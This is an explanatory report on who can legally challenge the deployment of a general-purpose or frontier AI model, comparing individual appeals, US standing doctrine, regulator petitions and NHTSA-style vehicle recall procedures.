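# Who can challenge the deployment of a general-purpose AI system

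## What it means to challenge a whole AI system

People object to artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways, and they have much better legal tools for the first. A case-level appeal is a request to correct or review one decision or output that affected one person. For example, if a bank's software turns down a loan application, the applicant can ask the bank for its reasons, correct a wrong figure in the file and, in some places, have a human look at the decision again. A system-level challenge is an objection to a model being deployed at all. Someone who has never dealt with the bank might make one because they believe that the AI model underneath its software is dangerous and that the company behind the model should take it off the market.

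Lawmakers have written detailed rules for a loan applicant who challenges a decision, but someone who objects to a whole AI system mostly has to use procedures written for other things, such as drugs, consumer goods, construction projects and personal data. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act.

### What the loan applicant can do

In the United States, a lender who rejects an application must send a written notice that either gives the specific reasons or offers to supply them within 30 days if the applicant asks within 60 days. This requirement comes from Regulation B, the federal credit-discrimination rule, which America's Credit Unions quotes in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* Even telling an enquirer that a past bankruptcy rules out a mortgage counts as denying an application, according to an example from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

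Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers decisions that a machine makes alone. The person affected can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, *Conceptualising Contestability*, 2021). After an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check, the EU's top court ruled that the customer was owed an explanation good enough to let them challenge the result (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

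Colorado went further than most US states in regulating AI, but it has since dropped the duties that applied to whole systems while keeping people's rights over individual decisions. On May 14, 2026, its governor signed a law that replaces the state's rules for "high-risk" AI systems with rules about "consequential decisions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Someone who gets an adverse outcome can correct the data behind it and ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Companies that use AI for these decisions no longer have to run a risk-management programme or assess the tool's impact, according to RMAI, a trade association for the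 debt-buying industry.

### Models, deployment, withdrawal and recall

Several companies may be involved in one loan refusal. A developer trains the model, a downstream provider builds a credit-scoring product on top of it, and a bank uses that product to assess applicants. An applicant contesting the refusal is challenging the bank, while someone objecting to the whole AI system is challenging the developer.

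The model in question is usually a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Under the AI Act's official definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, such a model "displays significant generality" and counts however the developer markets it. The definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before release. So, on the plain wording, someone who opposes a model ever being released is objecting to something that is not yet a general-purpose AI model in EU law.

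A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the leading edge of capability. California's SB 53, a 2025 law archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including any later fine-tuning by the developer.

"Deployment" is easy to misread because California uses it for what the developer does, while the EU uses it for what the user does. In California, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. In the EU, the "deployer" is whoever uses an AI system in their work, such as the bank in the example, while the developer "places the model on the market". The Californian sense is the useful one for system-level challenges, but it doesn't cover a company that uses a powerful model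 only internally.

Withdrawal means stopping further supply of a product. Recall means getting back, disabling or repairing a product that users already have. The AI Act has its own definitions of both terms, which refer to an AI system and don't mention the underlying model. The 2026 amendments left these definitions unchanged, as the marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows. The difference between withdrawal and recall hardly matters for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because cutting off access does both. It matters a lot when a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are free to download, because the developer can stop distributing copies but has no practical way to get the existing ones back.

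### Why appeals do not add up

If ten thousand loan applicants appealed and all won, the bank would issue ten thousand loans, but the AI model it used would still be on the market. Each appeal would concern the bank's decision, and the developer would take no part.

In September 2025, after complaints initiated by the privacy group noyb, the Austrian data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring the complainant without consent for use in automated decisions, according to the privacy blog datenschutz notizen. The order concerned only the complainant's data and did not change how the agency scored anyone else.

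Pooling claims helps up to a point. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) describes a US lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for many employers. The applicants allege discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it only supplied a tool and that its clients did the hiring. The court rejected that argument, and in 2025 it provisionally let the age claims proceed as a nationwide collective action. So a vendor can face a claim in court over a pattern of decisions across employers. But the harm is spread across thousands of applicants and many employers, the case remains unresolved, and employers have already turned away the applicants in it.

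It has just become harder for American borrowers to challenge the pattern behind an individual loan refusal. Under Regulation B, they could once argue that a neutral-looking lending practice fell harder on a protected group, whatever the lender intended. The CFPB removed this "effects test" from the regulation effective July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

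The harms that worry opponents of frontier models fit an appeals process even less well, because most of them have not happened. SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The listed routes include expert-level help with a biological weapon and a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. There would be no individual decision to appeal or reverse, either before or after such an event. The victims might have no account with the developer, no application on file and no output about them.

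Individual complaints have brought down whole systems before. In Arkansas, an algorithm called RUGS cut the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. One beneficiary wrote to the state asking it to turn the algorithm off. Three years later, after a state court had invalidated the algorithm, the state dropped it, as Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) recount in *The Fall of an Algorithm*. Arkansas replaced it with another automated tool. RUGS was also easier to challenge than a general-purpose model, because it was one formula that one agency used for one purpose, and everybody it hurt could point to a number on a letter.

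Regulators could also link the two levels so that individual complaints feed into policy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a public register of appeals and their outcomes, petitions to amend the rules, and a duty to respond to substantial points. This would help with loan decisions but would do much less for frontier models, because harms that lead to no appeals would not appear in the register.

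Much of the thinking on "contestability" starts from the individual. Australia's government proposed in 2019 that a person affected by an algorithm should be able to challenge its "use or output". The word "use" could have allowed objections to a whole system, at least from people the algorithm affects. Lyons and colleagues read the 65 published submissions that discussed the idea or related terms such as appeal and redress, and found little agreement about what contestability is, except that it protects individuals. For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design, who did distinguish individual from collective action. The experts also warned that explanations and appeals achieve little if the policy behind a system's deployment is at odds with trustworthy AI. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*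 (2026), the first collective decision about an AI system is whether anyone should develop and deploy it in a given setting at all.

### Who objects, and what happens

Pi and colleagues provide the fullest account of how people contest AI in practice. They gathered 87 candidate cases from an incident database, earlier academic studies and the press. They kept the 43 in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation, which excluded manifestos and general online complaints. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. They disagreed in 12 cases, which the three resolved together.

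By a count of the paper's case table, public-interest groups took part in 31 of the 43 cases, affected individuals in more than half, unions and other professional or employee groups in 14, and regulators in 12 (many cases involved more than one). Challengers targeted the system's outputs in 15 cases and its design in 24. Only three cases were about outputs alone. People who start by challenging a bad answer or an unfair score tend to go on to challenge the system that produced it.

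Sixteen cases ended with what Pi and colleagues code as abandonment. The category is broad, which makes the count less encouraging for system-level challenges. It includes a data centre that a Missouri town kept out and Cruise's recall of its robotaxi fleet to update the software. None of the sixteen cases concerned a general-purpose model.

The two cases closest to a system-level challenge against frontier AI both demanded a pause in development. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike to demand that the AI company Anthropic pause its work on artificial general intelligence. Pi and colleagues record no pause in either case, though they credit the letter with stirring debate about regulation. They say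 the letter failed because the harm was still in the future and the demand went against the commercial direction of the whole industry. They advise people in this position to build up evidence and procedural safeguards before demanding withdrawal.

I'd-rather-not-wait objections do sometimes succeed, however.

 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 in May 2019 to ban the city's own use of facial recognition, after 26 local organisations campaigned for a law against it. The harm there was largely anticipated too. The difference is that the campaigners had a body in front of them with the power to say yes. (Voters loosened the city's oversight of police surveillance tools in 2024, so even that win was partial.)

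None of these figures is a success rate. Pi and colleagues chose cases for variety, relied on public sources, and drew partly on the 40 campaigns that Johnson and colleagues had studied, 24 of which ended with the owner dropping the algorithm. In *To Build or Not to Build*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) used a broader source, a public repository of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies, and found 91 abandoned systems. Organisations dropped 77 of them (85%) only after deployment. The repository mostly records deployed systems, so it will miss many projects that were abandoned during development. Even so, there is little sign in any of this work that outsiders have stopped a general-purpose model before release.

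### Four questions to ask of any route

If the forum matters as much as San Francisco suggests, then the details of each legal route matter as well. Four questions bring them out:

1. Who may start the challenge?
2. What must they show?
3. Who decides, and can the challenger appeal a refusal?
4. What can the decision-maker order?

A European loan applicant can start a challenge by showing that a machine alone made a decision with serious effects on them. The lender reviews its own decision first, and the applicant can then go to a regulator or court. The usual remedy is a fresh decision. When someone wants a frontier model withdrawn, it is harder to say who can start a challenge, who reviews it and what remedy is available. The first question is the most confusing because people use "the right to challenge" to mean four different things.

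The weakest form of challenge is a right to complain, which lets a person give information to an authority and wait for it to act. Under SB 53, for example, any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

A petition is a formal request that a regulator act. Its value depends on whether the regulator has to answer, because a court can often review a reasoned refusal, but silence is much harder to challenge.

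Colorado's new law gives enforcement power only to the state attorney general, who may first allow a company 60 days to fix a violation. Residents who think a company is breaking the law can urge the attorney general to sue, but they cannot sue under that law themselves.

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court, and it is the only one of these that lets a private person force a judge to consider the matter. In US federal courts, it requires an injury in fact, meaning a concrete and particular harm that has happened or is imminent. This is hard to prove for a disaster that has not yet happened.

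## When a federal court will hear a claim about future risk

A US federal court can decide whether a frontier model is too dangerous only if someone with standing sues. Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", which judges read as requiring the plaintiff to have a personal stake in the dispute. Federal judges have let people sue over a small risk of future skin cancer, but they have been much more reluctant to allow suits over the risk of car crashes, and they refused to allow a suit alleging that the Earth would be destroyed.

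### Injury, causation and redress

The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Federal agencies must consult wildlife officials before funding a project that might wipe out a species. Conservation groups sued when the government decided that this duty did not cover projects in foreign countries. Two of their members gave evidence. Joyce Kelly had been to Egypt and hoped to return and see the Nile crocodile, and Amy Skilbred had been to Sri Lanka and hoped to see elephants and leopards there. When lawyers asked Skilbred when she would return, she said she didn't know and that there was a civil war going on. The Court held that these "some day" intentions were not enough, and the groups lost.

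Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, set out what every federal plaintiff must show:

- **Injury in fact:** a concrete, personal harm that is actual or imminent.
- **Causation:** a link between the harm and the defendant's conduct, as opposed to the independent choices of somebody outside the case.
- **Redress:** a likelihood, beyond speculation, that winning would fix the problem.

The burden of proving standing grows as the case goes on. General allegations may be enough at the start, but the plaintiff later needs sworn statements of specific facts, and must prove those facts at trial. A lawsuit over AI risk could survive the developer's early motion to dismiss and still fail for lack of standing a year or two later.

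Companies rarely have trouble meeting this test when they challenge rules that regulate them. When xAI challenges Colorado's AI law, for example, it objects to duties the law imposes on it. A member of the public who thinks the government regulates xAI too little must also show how the company would behave under stricter rules, and the Court said standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish from that position.

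### Harms that everyone shares

Under *Lujan*, people also cannot sue in federal court over a grievance they share with every other citizen. A clause in the Endangered Species Act let any person sue to enforce it, and the lower court thought this gave the conservation groups standing. The Supreme Court disagreed because wanting the government to obey the law is not a personal injury, and Congress cannot turn it into one by giving everybody a right to sue. So Congress could not open the federal courts to every opponent of a frontier model just by passing a similar clause.

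Extinction looks like the most widely shared grievance possible. Tan recounts that in the Large Hadron Collider case described below, the US government argued that the plaintiff had no personal injury because the collider could affect him only by destroying the entire world. By that reasoning, fewer people could sue to prevent a worse disaster.

A harm that many people share can still support a federal claim if it is concrete. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, explained this in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), a case about tyre-pressure warnings. Courts reject claims based on harms that are both shared and abstract, such as harm to the public's interest in seeing officials follow the law. Each victim of a mass accident suffers their own injuries. Death in an AI catastrophe would be concrete and personal in the same way,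 however many other people died. The plaintiff would have more difficulty showing that such a death is likely enough.

### How likely the harm must be

The U.S. Supreme Court set its strictest standard for how likely a future injury must be in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their conversations with people abroad. Some were already paying to avoid this, for example by travelling to meet contacts in person. The Court held, five to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that people cannot create an injury by spending money on precautions against a less certain harm.

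The majority conceded in a footnote that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead of requiring that harm be "certainly impending," and later opinions treat the two phrases as alternatives. The difference matters for AI because nobody can show that a catastrophe from a particular model is certainly impending, but a plaintiff might be able to show a substantial risk, depending on what "substantial" means. Sand, in *Standing Uncertainty*, argues that the footnote should be read in terms of expected value, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. On that reading, a small chance of losing one's life could be a bigger injury than an even chance of losing a hundred dollars.

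The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, had already moved some way towards this view in *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), a suit over meat from cattle too sick to walk. It accepted that the probability a plaintiff must show depends on how severe the harm would be. Other appeals courts have been stricter, and the courts have not agreed on a minimum probability.

Opponents of a model have one advantage because they want an injunction. The Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction if the risk is imminent and substantial, but cannot on its own support a claim for damages.

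### Counting cancers and car crashes

The most useful case for anyone suing over a small risk concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The damage lets more ultraviolet radiation through, which causes more skin cancer. In 2004 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted some uses from an international ban, allowing 16.8 million pounds of new production and consumption. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, said this was too much. Its expert predicted more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

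In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit at first dismissed the case for lack of standing. The judges had calculated the risk per year and found it trivial, because at that rate NRDC could expect to wait about 12,000 years for the first death among its members. The EPA's own expert then told the court that it made more sense to express the risk over a lifetime. Five months later, the judges withdrew their opinion and found standing.

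The lifetime risk that the rule would give any one person a nonfatal skin cancer was about 1 in 200,000 on the industry's figures and 1 in 129,000 on the EPA's. NRDC had nearly half a million members. Rounding up to 500,000:

- 500,000 ÷ 200,000 = 2.5 expected cases
- 500,000 ÷ 129,000 ≈ 3.9 expected cases

The court inferred that two to four NRDC members would develop cancer because of the rule, and said this was sufficient, even though NRDC couldn't identify which members they would be. The court didn't calculate the chance that at least one member would get cancer, but that chance helps to explain the result. If the cases are independent, it is 1 − e^(−2.5), or about 92%, at the lower estimate of 2.5 expected cases, and about 98% at the higher estimate.

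(Standing only got NRDC a hearing. It went on to lose because the international decisions it relied on were not law that a US court could enforce.)

Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, tried the same kind of argument a year later. Congress had ordered a rule requiring cars to warn drivers about badly under-inflated tyres, and Public Citizen thought the rule was too weak. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, wrote in the opinion that adding together 130,000 remote and speculative claims did not help Public Citizen, because each one was still remote and speculative. Otherwise, almost anyone could challenge almost any safety rule by pointing to a slightly safer alternative.

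Kavanaugh left the pesticide decision in place but read it as requiring both that the defendant's action substantially increase the risk and that the total risk, including that increase, be substantial. He added that judges should be very strict about what counts as substantial. The court asked Public Citizen for numbers.

In its second ruling in the case, the D.C. Circuit (2008) found Public Citizen's risk calculation unreliable. Public Citizen's statistician had estimated that the weaker rule raised each member's lifetime risk of death by between 1.2 and 8.3 in 100,000, which is a higher risk than in the pesticide case, and of a worse outcome. But the calculation included recalled tyres, which mostly fail because of defects, not low pressure. It also counted the cars in which Public Citizen's preferred standard would trigger an earlier warning, but not the 39% in which the warning would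 come later.

Public Citizen also complained that warning systems might not work with replacement tyres. It had previously told the regulator that a printed list of compatible tyres would be an acceptable solution. The complaint failed because the group offered no evidence that drivers were less safe under the actual rule than they would have been with such a list.

The judges also said that, if free to follow Supreme Court precedent alone, they would have agreed with a colleague who took a harder line against claims based on increased risk. The Supreme Court made such claims harder still in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), when it refused to accept a statistical likelihood that some member of a large group would be harmed and required the group to identify a specific member who would be. Mank (2011) examines what this means for the pesticide decision. He had argued in an earlier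 article that a "realistic threat" of harm would be a better test. The pesticide case is the best precedent an AI plaintiff has, but it is a shaky one.

### A claimed catastrophe from one model

Suppose a group with 500,000 members sues to have a frontier model withdrawn. The group claims that the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance, in each year of use, of contributing to a catastrophe that kills 1 in 100 Americans, and expects the model to be in use for two years. These figures are invented for the example.

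Each member's risk is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 2, or 1 in 50,000. Multiplying by 500,000 members gives 10 expected deaths.

| Claim | Risk to one person | Expected cases among members | Chance that at least one member is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide rule (nonfatal cancer, lifetime) | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 129,000 | 2.5 to 3.9 | 92% to 98% |
| Tyre rule (death, lifetime) | 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 12,000 | 1.6 to 10.8 | 79% to over 99% |
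| Invented AI claim (death, two years) | 1 in 50,000 | 10 | 0.2% |

The AI claim is much stronger than the pesticide claim on the first two measures, but the last column shows a difference. Skin cancers happen one by one, so an average of 2.5 cases means that somebody will almost certainly fall ill. A catastrophe would harm thousands of members at once or none, and the average of 10 deaths comes from a 0.2% chance of about 5,000 deaths. This difference may not matter to a judge who accepts expected value, but it probably will to a judge looking for an "imminent" injury.

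The size of the catastrophe also matters a lot. California's SB 53 counts an incident with just over 50 deaths as catastrophic. If the model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing such an incident, the risk to a random American would be about 1 in 7 billion a year. Claiming standing based on risk to the general population is only worth attempting for disasters that would kill far more than 50 people. People who could show that they live or work near a likely target would have a stronger claim.

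Total extinction would kill every member of a group, so the group could solve the problem from *Summers* by naming anyone on its membership list as a victim. Each member's risk would equal the probability of extinction. A claimed chance of 1 in 1,000 a year would be very large by the standards of the pesticide case, but it would be hard to prove.

In the pesticide case, both sides used a model built by the EPA's expert, and their estimates differed by less than a factor of two. No comparable model exists for AI catastrophe. If the developer's expert puts the yearly chance at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected number of deaths among members falls from 10 to 0.01. The judge would then have to choose between two educated guesses. The D.C. Circuit has already rejected a far better-documented estimate in a case about recalled tyres.

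The plaintiffs may also struggle to tie the risk to one company's model. A person who used AI to make a biological weapon would be an independent third party, and *Lujan* makes standing harder to show when the injury depends on such a person's choices. If several companies offered models of similar ability, withdrawing one might change little. If the attacker would switch to a competitor nine times out of ten, winning would remove only a tenth of the risk the plaintiffs claimed. That tenth is 1 in 500,000 per member and one expected death, which is below the pesticide figures.

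The same fact also makes redress harder to show, because an order against one American company does not bind its foreign competitors or recover model weights already downloaded. Plaintiffs could partly address this by suing all the leading American developers together. They could also challenge a model clearly ahead of the rest in some dangerous ability, because an attacker would have no good substitute, at least until the others catch up.

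### The Large Hadron Collider

The closest precedent for an extinction claim is a lawsuit over a particle collider. In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border that smashes subatomic particles together. They alleged that it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or start a runaway reaction that would turn the planet into "strange" matter or destroy it through magnetic particles called monopoles.

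The collider belonged to CERN, a European research organisation, but Wagner and Sancho also sued the US agencies that had helped pay for it. They argued that those agencies should have prepared an environmental impact statement first. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case without deciding whether they had standing. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. Chief Judge Helen Gillmor held that this involvement was too small to make the collider a "major Federal action", so the environmental statute did not apply. She acknowledged that the scientific debate concerned more people than physicists, but said it belonged in the political process.

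Two years later, in *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal, this time on standing. The court held that even a plaintiff suing over a skipped procedure must show a credible threat of harm, and that Wagner had only a speculative fear. It added that he would have failed on causation and redress anyway. CERN controlled the collider and had never been properly served, so an order against the US government would have had no effect.

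Lawyers should be cautious about relying on this ruling, which is three pages long and which the court marked as nonprecedential. The court also did not say that extinction is too widely shared to count as an injury, although the government had argued this in the lower court.

Suits elsewhere also failed. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) reports that a Swiss court dismissed one because CERN had immunity by treaty. The European Court of Human Rights refused to halt the collider in a brief email that gave no reasons. No court ruled on whether the collider was safe.

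An AI plaintiff would start from a better position than Wagner in two ways. First, the developer controls its own model and operates in the United States, so the plaintiff could sue it directly instead of suing the American funders of a project run by CERN. Second, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that leading AI companies have acknowledged that their technology could someday destroy humanity, whereas CERN's safety reviewers had found no basis for any concern. Those acknowledgments might well be enough for a "credible threat" in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where several of the leading developers are based. But a chief executive's worry about AI in general does not establish how likely a particular model is to cause harm.

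Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were sceptical that a suit over future risk from AI would work. Federal courts have had little chance to rule on the question. Public Citizen and three other nonprofits made the most direct attempt so far in November 2026, when they sued five AI companies in a California state court.

Johnson is more optimistic about what judges could do if they ever reached the merits, and he lists artificially intelligent machines among the technologies that might one day produce a real doomsday case. His best precedent is *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1946), in which a railway wanted to stop a mine from removing the supports beneath a mountainside. The trial judge thought a deadly landslide onto a passing train was too unlikely to justify an injunction. The appeals court reversed, saying that a court of equity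 "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

That sentence is very useful to an AI plaintiff, but the railway had three advantages that an AI plaintiff lacks. It owned the track under that particular mountain, it was suing the company doing the digging, and stopping the digging would have removed the danger.

Johnson also explains why expert evidence would be so difficult. Judges normally ask whether a theory can be tested and whether other scientists accept it. Nobody can safely test a theory about the end of the world, and most of the scientists who understand the risk work in the field being challenged. He thinks this makes general acceptance nearly worthless as evidence in the collider case. The same concern applies less strongly to AI, because many AI researchers have publicly criticised the industry.

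### Groups that spend their own money

Advocacy groups have also sometimes sued in federal court by claiming that the defendant injured the organisation itself by forcing it to spend money. The Supreme Court largely rejected this argument in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024).

The case was about mifepristone, an abortion drug. In 2016 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed its use up to ten weeks of pregnancy instead of seven, let some health workers other than doctors prescribe it, and required fewer clinic visits. In 2021 it stopped enforcing the in-person visit requirement. Several doctors and medical associations that oppose abortion sued. They neither prescribed nor took the drug, and the FDA was not requiring them to do anything.

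The doctors said they might have to act against their conscience by treating women with complications. The Court agreed that this could be an injury. But federal law already protects doctors who refuse to take part in abortions, and the plaintiffs could not identify any doctor who had been forced to act against their conscience since the rules changed.

They also argued that treating these patients would take time away from others and expose the doctors to lawsuits and higher insurance costs. The Court found this too speculative. It also worried that if treating extra patients were enough, an emergency doctor could sue whenever the government raised a speed limit. By the same logic, a hospital planner or a security engineer who would have to deal with the aftermath of an AI-assisted attack could not sue on that basis.

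The associations argued that the FDA's decisions had made them pay for their own studies, file petitions and campaign to inform the public, which left less money for other work. The Court answered that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and advocating against something it opposes. The associations had relied on *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which a housing group could sue a landlord who had lied to Black renters about vacant flats. The Court said that the landlord's lies had directly interfered with the group's existing counselling service, and declined to extend the case further.

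This is a serious problem for AI safety nonprofits, since much of their work is testing models, publishing warnings and lobbying. Spending money on that work, however reasonable, does not give them standing in federal court. California's state courts grant organisations standing more readily. A nonprofit can still sue in federal court on behalf of its members, as NRDC did, but then the arithmetic above applies again. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately to question whether associations should be able to sue for their members at all.

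All nine justices agreed with the result and rejected the argument that somebody must be able to sue. If nobody has standing, opponents of a policy can raise their objections with Congress, the president or the regulator.

### When the regulator refuses to act

People who ask a regulator to act may be unable to challenge its refusal in court. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners awaiting execution by lethal injection asked the FDA to act against the drugs involved because it had never approved them for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the prisoners sued. Although their own lives were at stake, they lost because the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they have no power to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

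The Court reasoned that an agency has limited staff, has to decide which violations are worth pursuing, and knows more than a judge about its chances of success. It added that an agency doesn't use the government's power against anybody when it refuses to act. The Court compared the decision to a prosecutor's choice not to bring charges.

The presumption can be overcome if Congress has given the agency firm instructions about when it must enforce a law. The Court left open whether the presumption applies when an agency refuses to act only because it wrongly believes it has no authority, or when it has adopted a policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its duties. If a federal agency declines a request to take a frontier model off the market, the challenger needs to find a statute that tells the agency when it must act. A general power to police unsafe or unfair products is unlikely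 to be enough.

An opponent of an AI model has a better chance of getting a court to review an agency's refusal if the request was for a general safety standard rather than for action against a single company. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars and held that its reasons were inadequate. Massachusetts had standing because rising seas were taking its coastline, and the Court gave it extra leeway because it was a state. Private petitioners don't get that leeway, and judges are very deferential when they review a refusal to make a rule.

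## Product recalls and consumer-safety petitions

Anyone can petition the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, to order a recall of a car. The agency must grant or deny the petition within 120 days and publish its reasons if it denies it. Nobody has an equivalent right for AI models. But a recall is the most familiar way to get a dangerous product out of circulation, and NHTSA has been answering petitions since the 1970s, so its record gives a fair idea of what a right to an answer achieves.

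### How a car recall starts

Most car recalls start with the manufacturer, and a petition matters mainly when the manufacturer does nothing. The steps below come from NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) and the two federal statutes behind it.

1. A manufacturer that knows, or should know, about a safety defect has five working days to report it to NHTSA, along with a plan to fix it. It must then write to owners within 60 days and offer a free remedy.
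2. Any "interested person" can petition NHTSA for a recall order or a new safety standard under the U.S. Code (49 U.S.C. 30162). The petition has to state facts showing that the order or standard is necessary and briefly describe what NHTSA should do.
3. NHTSA reviews the technical evidence and decides within 120 days whether to take the matter further.
4. If it does, staff open an investigation. They demand data from the manufacturer, and may go on to test vehicles and question rival companies.
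5. If the evidence points to a defect, NHTSA asks for a recall, and the manufacturer ordinarily agrees. If it refuses, NHTSA can hear from the company and any other interested person, make a final decision and order the company to notify owners and fix the cars, under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*. The Justice Department can enforce this in court.

A defect counts only if it creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, or of death or injury in one.

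Drivers can also send NHTSA an ordinary complaint. A complaint describes one incident, like a case-level appeal, while a petition argues that many vehicles share a problem, like a system-level challenge. Drivers file complaints far more often than petitions. In the first three months of 2026, the agency received 20,262 complaints and opened nine investigations, while companies began 226 recalls, according to NHTSA's *Office of Defects Investigation Quarterly Metrics*.

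Petitions account for a small share of NHTSA's investigations. AI Analytics' *NHTSA ODI investigations*, a tally of the agency's public records, counts 502 defect petitions among 5,334 investigations of all kinds. Most petitions end with NHTSA finding no defect, according to Sidley's *Open for Business* (2025), a law firm's review of recent cases. Of the 28 investigations that Sidley found NHTSA had opened between mid-March and the end of November 2025, only one came from a petition by a member of the public.

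NHTSA also tends to answer late. The Associated Press (2014) reviewed all 15 petitions that drivers had filed since 2010 and found that the agency had missed its 120-day deadline on 12 of them. There is no penalty for missing it. In March 2023, Costas Lakafossis petitioned for the recall of every Tesla made since 2013, arguing that the controls made drivers more likely to press the wrong pedal. NHTSA denied the petition because it found no sign of a safety defect. *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (Sriram, 2026) reports that the decision took three years. On November 19, 2026, NHTSA opened its review of a petition, dated August 11, about breathalyser devices that stop drunk people starting their cars. By then, 100 of the 120 days had passed.

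A petition can still lead to a recall. In November 2009 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, asked NHTSA to investigate fires in Jeeps with fuel tanks behind the rear axle. The agency took more than nine months to agree. Its investigators linked the fires to 51 deaths, and in June 2013 Chrysler, Jeep's manufacturer, announced a recall. The remedy was a trailer hitch to shield the tank in low-speed crashes. Chrysler maintained throughout that the cars were no worse than comparable ones.

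The Jeep case suggests that the most valuable thing a petitioner can get is an investigation. Damavandi and Astvansh (2024), in *Unveiling Regulatory Operations*, found that 309 of the 577 investigations NHTSA closed between 2009 and mid-2021, or 54%, led to at least one recall. On average, though, the agency opened an investigation nearly five years after the first complaint about the problem.

### When the regulator says no

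Under the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988), a petitioner generally cannot appeal a refusal. The Center for Auto Safety had asked NHTSA to reopen an investigation into Ford cars built between 1966 and 1979, and NHTSA had refused. In 1987 two of the three judges ruled that a court should review the refusal in full, including the engineering evidence. After the dissenter, Robert Bork, left the court and was replaced on the panel, the court reversed that ruling in 1988.

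The case depended on the wording of NHTSA's own regulation, which told the agency to grant a petition if there was a "reasonable possibility" that it would lead to a recall order. The new majority thought this left NHTSA free to consider its budget, its other priorities and its chances of winning in court, and that judges had no way to review how it weighed them. The refusal therefore fell under the presumption against review in *Heckler v. Chaney*. Chief Judge Patricia Wald dissented, pointing out that NHTSA had denied this petition purely on engineering grounds, which judges could have checked.

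The court left a way around its ruling. It said that nothing in the statute prevents review, and that judges can hold an agency to a definite test if it adopts one. NHTSA has since made its test less definite. *Notification of agency action on the petition*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations amended in 1995, lets the agency consider resources, priorities and the likelihood of success in litigation, among other things. NHTSA cited those factors when it responded to a petition, first filed in December 2019, for the recall of three Tesla models. A petitioner who has heard nothing after 120 days can ask a court to order a decision, but the agency can still decide against them.

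A similar petition right for frontier models would need to specify when the regulator must grant a petition, because a deadline and a duty to give reasons are not enough.

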